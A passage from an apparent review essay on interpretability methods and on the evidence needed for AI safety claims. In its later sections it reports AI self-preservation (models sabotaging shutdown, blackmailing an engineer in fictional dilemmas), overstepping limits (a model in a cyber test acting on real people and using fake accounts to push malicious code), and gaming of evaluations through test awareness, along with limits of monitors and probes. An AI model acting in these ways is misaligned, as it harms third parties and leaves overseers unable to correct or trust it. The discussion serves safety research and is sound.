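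The small figure is compatible with the large interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for name movers, even though $T$ is the same kind of double difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the whole prompt, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head. The bound that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved allows only a smaller interaction when the change elsewhere is smaller. The four-point test also forces the name mover's output, so it can't measure how an S-inhibition head changes the name mover's attention.

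Kadu and colleagues tried to predict $T$ without the additional runs by fitting a cubic model to single-head patches. Its error was 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. There seems to be no substitute for the additional runs that takes less compute, and GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting groups of three.

The formula doesn't require both changes to be patches. If A were a weight edit, $T$ would measure whether a patching result still holds after the edit. Kadu and colleagues didn't try this, but it would directly compare two levels.

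### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition divides a network into units other than heads and neurons. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits that vector into a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process each input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each input must use as few of them as possible, and each must be simple, meaning that it spans few directions and layers. The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the $k$ components that matter most and trains them to reproduce the original output.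 APD recovered the expected mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. It takes a lot of computation, because every component is as large as the whole network, and the user has to choose $k$.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into pieces of the form $u_c v_c^\top$, which read one direction and write another. A small trained network gives each piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. SPD then replaces the matrix with

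$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can lose any fraction of its strength. Leaving out one auxiliary term, the training objective is

$$\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

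up to a scaling of the first term. The first term makes the pieces add up to the original matrix. The second penalises any change in the output ($D$ measures the difference), and the third pushes the importances towards zero.

The random numbers matter because it must be possible to remove the unimportant pieces in any combination. In the three-carrier toy model, ablating the carriers one at a time on input B suggests that none of them matters. But removing two can raise the score to zero, so even if this stricter test required only that the answer stay the same, at least two of the three would have to count as important, though the test wouldn't determine which two.

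On the toy model with 100 functions, APD had split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, but SPD treated it as a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. They had been unsure of the right answer themselves, so researchers can't always tell whether a decomposition is correct, even on a toy model.

### Decomposing a language model

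*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a full language model. It covered everything except the embedding matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the removals that damage the model most, and a penalty that discourages one piece from doing several unrelated jobs. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token.

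A head-by-head analysis would split up what some pieces did. For example, one query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention.

The description is far from complete. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training, or 27% when the other pieces were partially removed at random. The adversary did much more damage, raising the KL divergence from the original output (zero if the two distributions are identical) to 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference in circuits that an input barely uses, but they haven't settled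 on how much robustness is enough.

They also tested whether the pieces help with editing. They manually changed the direction written by a piece involved in emoticons, so that the model would complete ":" with "o". A LoRA trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. A LoRA trained on 10 examples did less damage to nearby tokens than the manual edit but more elsewhere. They had picked this task because few pieces seemed to be involved, so it is a favourable case for manual editing.

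Parameter decomposition joins the levels because each piece is part of the weights, reads and writes directions in activation space, and has an importance on each input. But the equivalence from Khemais still applies. Removing $u_c v_c^\top$ at one token subtracts $u_c(v_c^\top x)$ from the matrix's output, where $x$ is now the activation entering the matrix. This is zero ablation of a direction, and removing part of the piece is a partial dose of the same ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues count not having to choose a baseline in activation space as an advantage, but removing a piece in effect uses a baseline of zero.

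The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but a test four months later was less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD and their own method, ASPD, to one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and had it pick the one that doesn't. For Gemma, it picked correctly 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing.

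ASPD ties each piece to one activation feature, which switches the piece on or off, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole network's. On the IOI task, it found a piece of a duplicate-token head and a piece of an induction head that both feed an S-inhibition head. This is more detailed than the staged account in *Weight Patching*, which stops at neurons and heads. To get this result, Cao and colleagues dropped the training terms that make pieces removable in any combination, because those terms had mixed or harmful effects. An ASPD piece may be easier to interpret than a VPD piece, but there is less reason to expect that the network can work without it when it is switched off.

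### Stating what an experiment can identify

The simplest proposal requires no new method. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask authors to state the exact quantity they estimate, the kinds of intervention it concerns, and the rival explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. They also sort claims into Pearl's three levels of causal claims. For refusal, an associational claim is that certain activations predict it. An interventional claim is that changing those activations alters how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular jailbroken prompt if those activations had been different.

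Researchers using their checklist state which of these levels the method supports and which the claim needs. If the claim needs more than the method supports, they should run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also state which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and which models, tasks and languages the result covers.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A language model made these judgements with some human oversight. When seven language models repeated the exercise, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, so the rate is very uncertain.

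The upper two levels are also harder to separate in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues classify interchange interventions inconsistently. Their checklist lists them as evidence for counterfactuals, but their coding rules class the same operation, as used in DAS, as interventional.

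Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics. A paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and what strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each, and explain what would change if they failed. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", and they give four examples of the difference:

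| Method | What authors usually report | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | size of the patch's effect | whether the effect used a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with autoencoder features | change in behaviour | whether the features are the model's own units |
| Causal abstraction with DAS | IIA | whether the optimiser found a spurious alignment |
| Probing with ablation | effect of the ablation | whether the information was in one place and all of it was removed |

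Lin and Liu checked 10 papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders of that larger sample saw only abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text.

Lin and Liu say reviewers should look for real tests and possible refutations, since authors could otherwise paste in a standard paragraph and carry on as before. Statistics can help with part of this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines a result as the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. Its guarantees allow for researchers monitoring or adapting the experiment as it runs. On IOI circuits, this approach showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support, but it can't show that the chosen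 interventions were the right ones.

### Applying all three to one disagreement

The proposals address the mismatch between causal tracing and fact editing in different ways. A reporting standard would have exposed the mismatch early by requiring researchers to state that tracing and the rewrite score measure different quantities. This statement would take a paragraph, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide which layer to edit.

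A four-point test that uses the ROME edit as one of its two changes would show whether the traced layer still has the same effect after the edit. The test needs a few more runs per fact. It would detect an interaction between the two changes but wouldn't explain what causes it.

Parameter decomposition tries to produce the explanation itself, a list of the weights that the model needs to recall the fact. It also takes far more compute than the other two methods. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters as GPT-J, which Hase and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues worked on single matrices, whereas recalling a fact involves MLPs and attention heads in many layers.

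## Which level does a safety claim need?

The right level of evidence for a safety claim depends on which cases the claim covers. When a developer calls a model safe, the claim usually covers cases nobody can test directly, such as prompts users haven't written yet or changes other people might make to the weights. That makes the developer's job harder than that of an engineer who wants to correct one fact, who can try several layers and keep the edit that works.

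A claim about behaviour covers inputs. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs that a model with weights $\theta$ will meet in use, the claim is that

$$P_{x \sim D}\big[\text{model } \theta \text{ acts badly on } x\big]$$

is small. Researchers can test this by sampling from $D$, without knowing anything about the model's internals. A claim that a capability is absent from a model with public weights also covers edits. It means that

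$$\max_{\Delta\theta \in B}\; C(\theta + \Delta\theta)$$

is low, where $C$ measures the capability and $B$ contains every weight edit that an attacker could afford. Prompting the original model measures only $C(\theta)$, which can be far below this maximum. A claim about the model's reasons is different again, because it implies that the model would have acted differently if the reason had been absent.

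### Five claims and their evidence

| Claim | Most direct evidence | Evidence that could refute it | Reassuring but not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well on the inputs it will meet | Input: realistic, varied prompts and records of actual use | Representation: suppress recognition of tests and see whether behaviour gets worse | A high score on a benchmark that the model can recognise |
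| It behaves well for a stated reason | Representation: change the state that represents the reason and see whether the behaviour follows | Input: prompts on which rival reasons predict different actions | Written reasoning that gives the reason |
| A monitor reads the state that drives the behaviour | Activation: replace and remove the monitored state, and check the behaviour each time | Weights: train the model to behave differently and see whether the monitor notices | An accurate probe, or successful steering |
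| A capability is absent even if users can change the weights | Weights: fine-tune the model as an attacker would | Representation: remove or add a direction and see whether the capability returns | The failure of every prompt attack |
| A fix will hold on new inputs and after further training | Weights: continue training on other tasks, then test again | Input: situations unlike those in the corrective training | Almost no failures on a test that resembles the training cases |

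The second level matters because each kind of evidence misses different things. Realistic prompts, however many, can't show what a model would do if it stopped treating them as tests. In the unlearning experiments, models that withstood every prompt attack regained most of their hazardous knowledge after a few steps of fine-tuning.

The claim about a monitor is the easiest to overstate. Wang and Veitch could change a model's truthfulness by editing heads that a monitor chosen by probing would ignore. Reading the state is also difficult. Donnelly and colleagues tried probes, activation oracles and 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into words, but these didn't reliably predict their model's marker.

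A recent incident shows why a claim about a model's reasons needs more than behavioural evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good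 behaviour in the test, but they lead to different predictions about what the models will do when they don't think they are being tested.

### Changing the prompt: shutdown resistance

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did this. One explanation is that the models have acquired a drive to preserve themselves.

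Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that explanation in 2025 by changing the prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems, running a command to request each one. The third request also returned a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made the next request immediately, so saving its answers first counted as a failure. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

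| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, but did not rule one out. Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

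A simple model makes it clearer how much the experiment can establish. Suppose that a model resists when

$$t + p > c$$

where $t$ is the pull of the unfinished task, $p$ is any pull towards self-preservation, and $c$ is the weight the model gives to the shutdown instruction. Stating the priority clearly raises $c$, and waiting until the task is finished sets $t$ to zero. Complete compliance in either condition shows that $p$ is too small to outweigh the instruction, but not that $p$ is zero. The threat of replacement should raise $p$, but the team tested it only together with the clearest instruction. Making the same threat after the task was finished, with an ordinary request to shut down, would have been a more direct test of a survival drive.

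Besides changing the priority, the clearer prompt told the model to keep requesting tasks, because Gemini had sometimes issued no command, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and this bound applies only to that prompt.

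Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't end it, and when the team tried them in its own environment, they were less effective than the team's prompts. "Incomplete Tasks" reports that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers would normally put a safety rule. The input experiments therefore weaken the explanation that models resist shutdown to survive, but they don't support a claim that models will accept shutdown in general.

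Starting with an internal experiment would not have been better. Even if researchers had found a direction that differs between resisting and complying runs, and had changed the behaviour by steering along it, the direction might have represented either the goal of finishing the task or the possibility that the shutdown was a puzzle. Separating these explanations requires prompts that vary one factor at a time, as the team's conditions began to do. With such prompts, researchers could build a direction from each contrast and test whether removing it affects only the corresponding kind of resistance.

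### Changing the weights: training against blackmail

Corrective training is a weight edit in which an optimiser, rather than a researcher, determines which weights change. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training aimed at the same fault. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

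| Additional training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training look equally good by this measure, but they differed on a broader automated audit, where the model trained to give advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on the separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

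A released model followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

For the advice data, the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on the same kinds of question without that step left misbehaviour at 19%, so the subject matter doesn't explain the data's success. The researchers infer that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of right actions. These explanations are in the answers that users see, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning for these datasets. They acknowledge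 that they lack a complete mechanistic explanation for several of their results.

In one of their input experiments, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave, a tendency the original training seems to have missed. They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. With a large and well-constructed set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

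To test whether such improvements last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model and trained each with reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage throughout. This is evidence that the improvements survive one kind of further training, but the researchers had picked the environments most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Training that rewards other behaviour would be a harder test. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

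The blackmail test and the separate audits disagree even though both are input-level evidence. They differ in how close their inputs are to the training data. A developer who repeatedly adjusts the training until a test improves can bring the training data closer to that test without noticing, and the test then gradually stops showing how the model behaves on new inputs.

No one has yet compared what these two kinds of training change inside the model. If both reduced blackmail through the same internal change, patching activations between the two trained models should barely change their behaviour in the audits. If training on dilemmas mainly taught the model to recognise that kind of dilemma, suppressing that recognition should bring the blackmail back in that model but not in the other.

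### How an outside reviewer weighs the evidence

Developers combine many such results into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. It makes separate claims about what models could do secretly, how likely they are to have undetected misalignment, and how well safeguards would limit the harm. It supports the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

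METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

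In terms of the five claims, the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rested it mostly on a claim about missing capabilities instead of claims about good behaviour. That claim is easier to test, because people can see whether a model succeeds at a task. But a model might hide an ability, so the test should include training it to perform the task as well as asking it to. The argument also weakens as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about motives might still apply to them.

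In an earlier review, METR (2026) explained the concern about behavioural tests more fully. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be others.

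A calculation shows how much a lack of sensitivity matters. Suppose that the odds of misalignment are 1 to 9 before testing, that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned model passes whenever it recognises a test and half of the time otherwise. After the model passes $n$ tests, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times P(\text{a misaligned model passes all } n \text{ tests})$$

If a misaligned model recognises each test independently with a probability of 0.9, it passes a single test with a probability of 0.95 and all of 20 tests with a probability of 0.36. In that case, twenty passes lower the odds that the model is misaligned to about 1 to 25. But if it has a 0.9 probability of recognising all the tests and a 0.1 probability of recognising none, twenty passes lower the odds only to about 1 to 10, and adding more tests of the same kind barely helps. An intervention that reduces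 recognition would help more, but the steering experiments on evaluation awareness have not reliably reduced it.

METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Records of real use avoid much of the problem of models recognizing tests, because most of the prompts aren't tests. They are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, or about a model waiting for an unusual opportunity. They also come too late to help decide whether to release the model.

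Outside reviewers also have limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a report can judge whether the evidence supports its claims, but they can't run missing interventions, which are the main gap for several of the claims in the table.

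### Is mechanism needed at all?

Some researchers think good behaviour and reliable control are enough for most purposes. One of the Google DeepMind researchers defended a version of this view when discussing the shutdown results, arguing that the worst long-term dangers become much easier to deal with if developers can set a model's goals for each session in plain language, along with limits that override those goals. On this view, a model that adopts a goal from its prompt is a powerful and dangerous tool, but people can direct it. The frightening case is a model with its own goal that persists across contexts.

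A critic replied that an explicit instruction can suppress each unwanted behaviour without changing the reasoning that produces it. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model without a lasting goal could still be dangerous if it worked out in each session that staying switched on is useful. An instruction about shutdown also wouldn't stop the same model from, for example, reporting its user to the authorities.

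The researcher and the critic both predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have ended the resistance in this experiment. The researcher blamed the strangeness of the situation, in which the model couldn't tell what the user wanted, while the critic took the predicted failure as a sign that developers would have to name each unwanted behaviour separately. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement without knowing the mechanism, by giving models general limits and testing them in many situations that the limits don't mention.

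"Teaching Claude Why" offers practical support for the pragmatic view. Kutasov and colleagues improved several released models by checking each change against tests kept out of training, without fully understanding why their methods worked. But they say their auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

A more basic objection to behavioural tests is that a model can pass them for the wrong reason. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that outside investigators should form hypotheses about risk, look for many kinds of evidence, not just interpretability, and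 publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later systems.

The objection is right that behavioural tests can't distinguish a schemer from a well-meaning model if the two would act identically in every test. But internal methods may not be able to distinguish them either, given the problems with dormant pathways and unreliable probes. So at present, neither behavioural nor internal evidence alone can support a developer's claim that a model behaves well because it has good values.

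How much this matters depends on how the model is used. For a coding assistant whose work people review and whose mistakes they can undo, tests on realistic inputs and a record of actual use are usually enough, because failures will show up and developers can correct them. If an agent can recognise most tests and could do irreversible damage in one attempt, its developer needs evidence about why it behaves well, or must base the safety claim on limits to what the agent can do, as METR's reviewers did.
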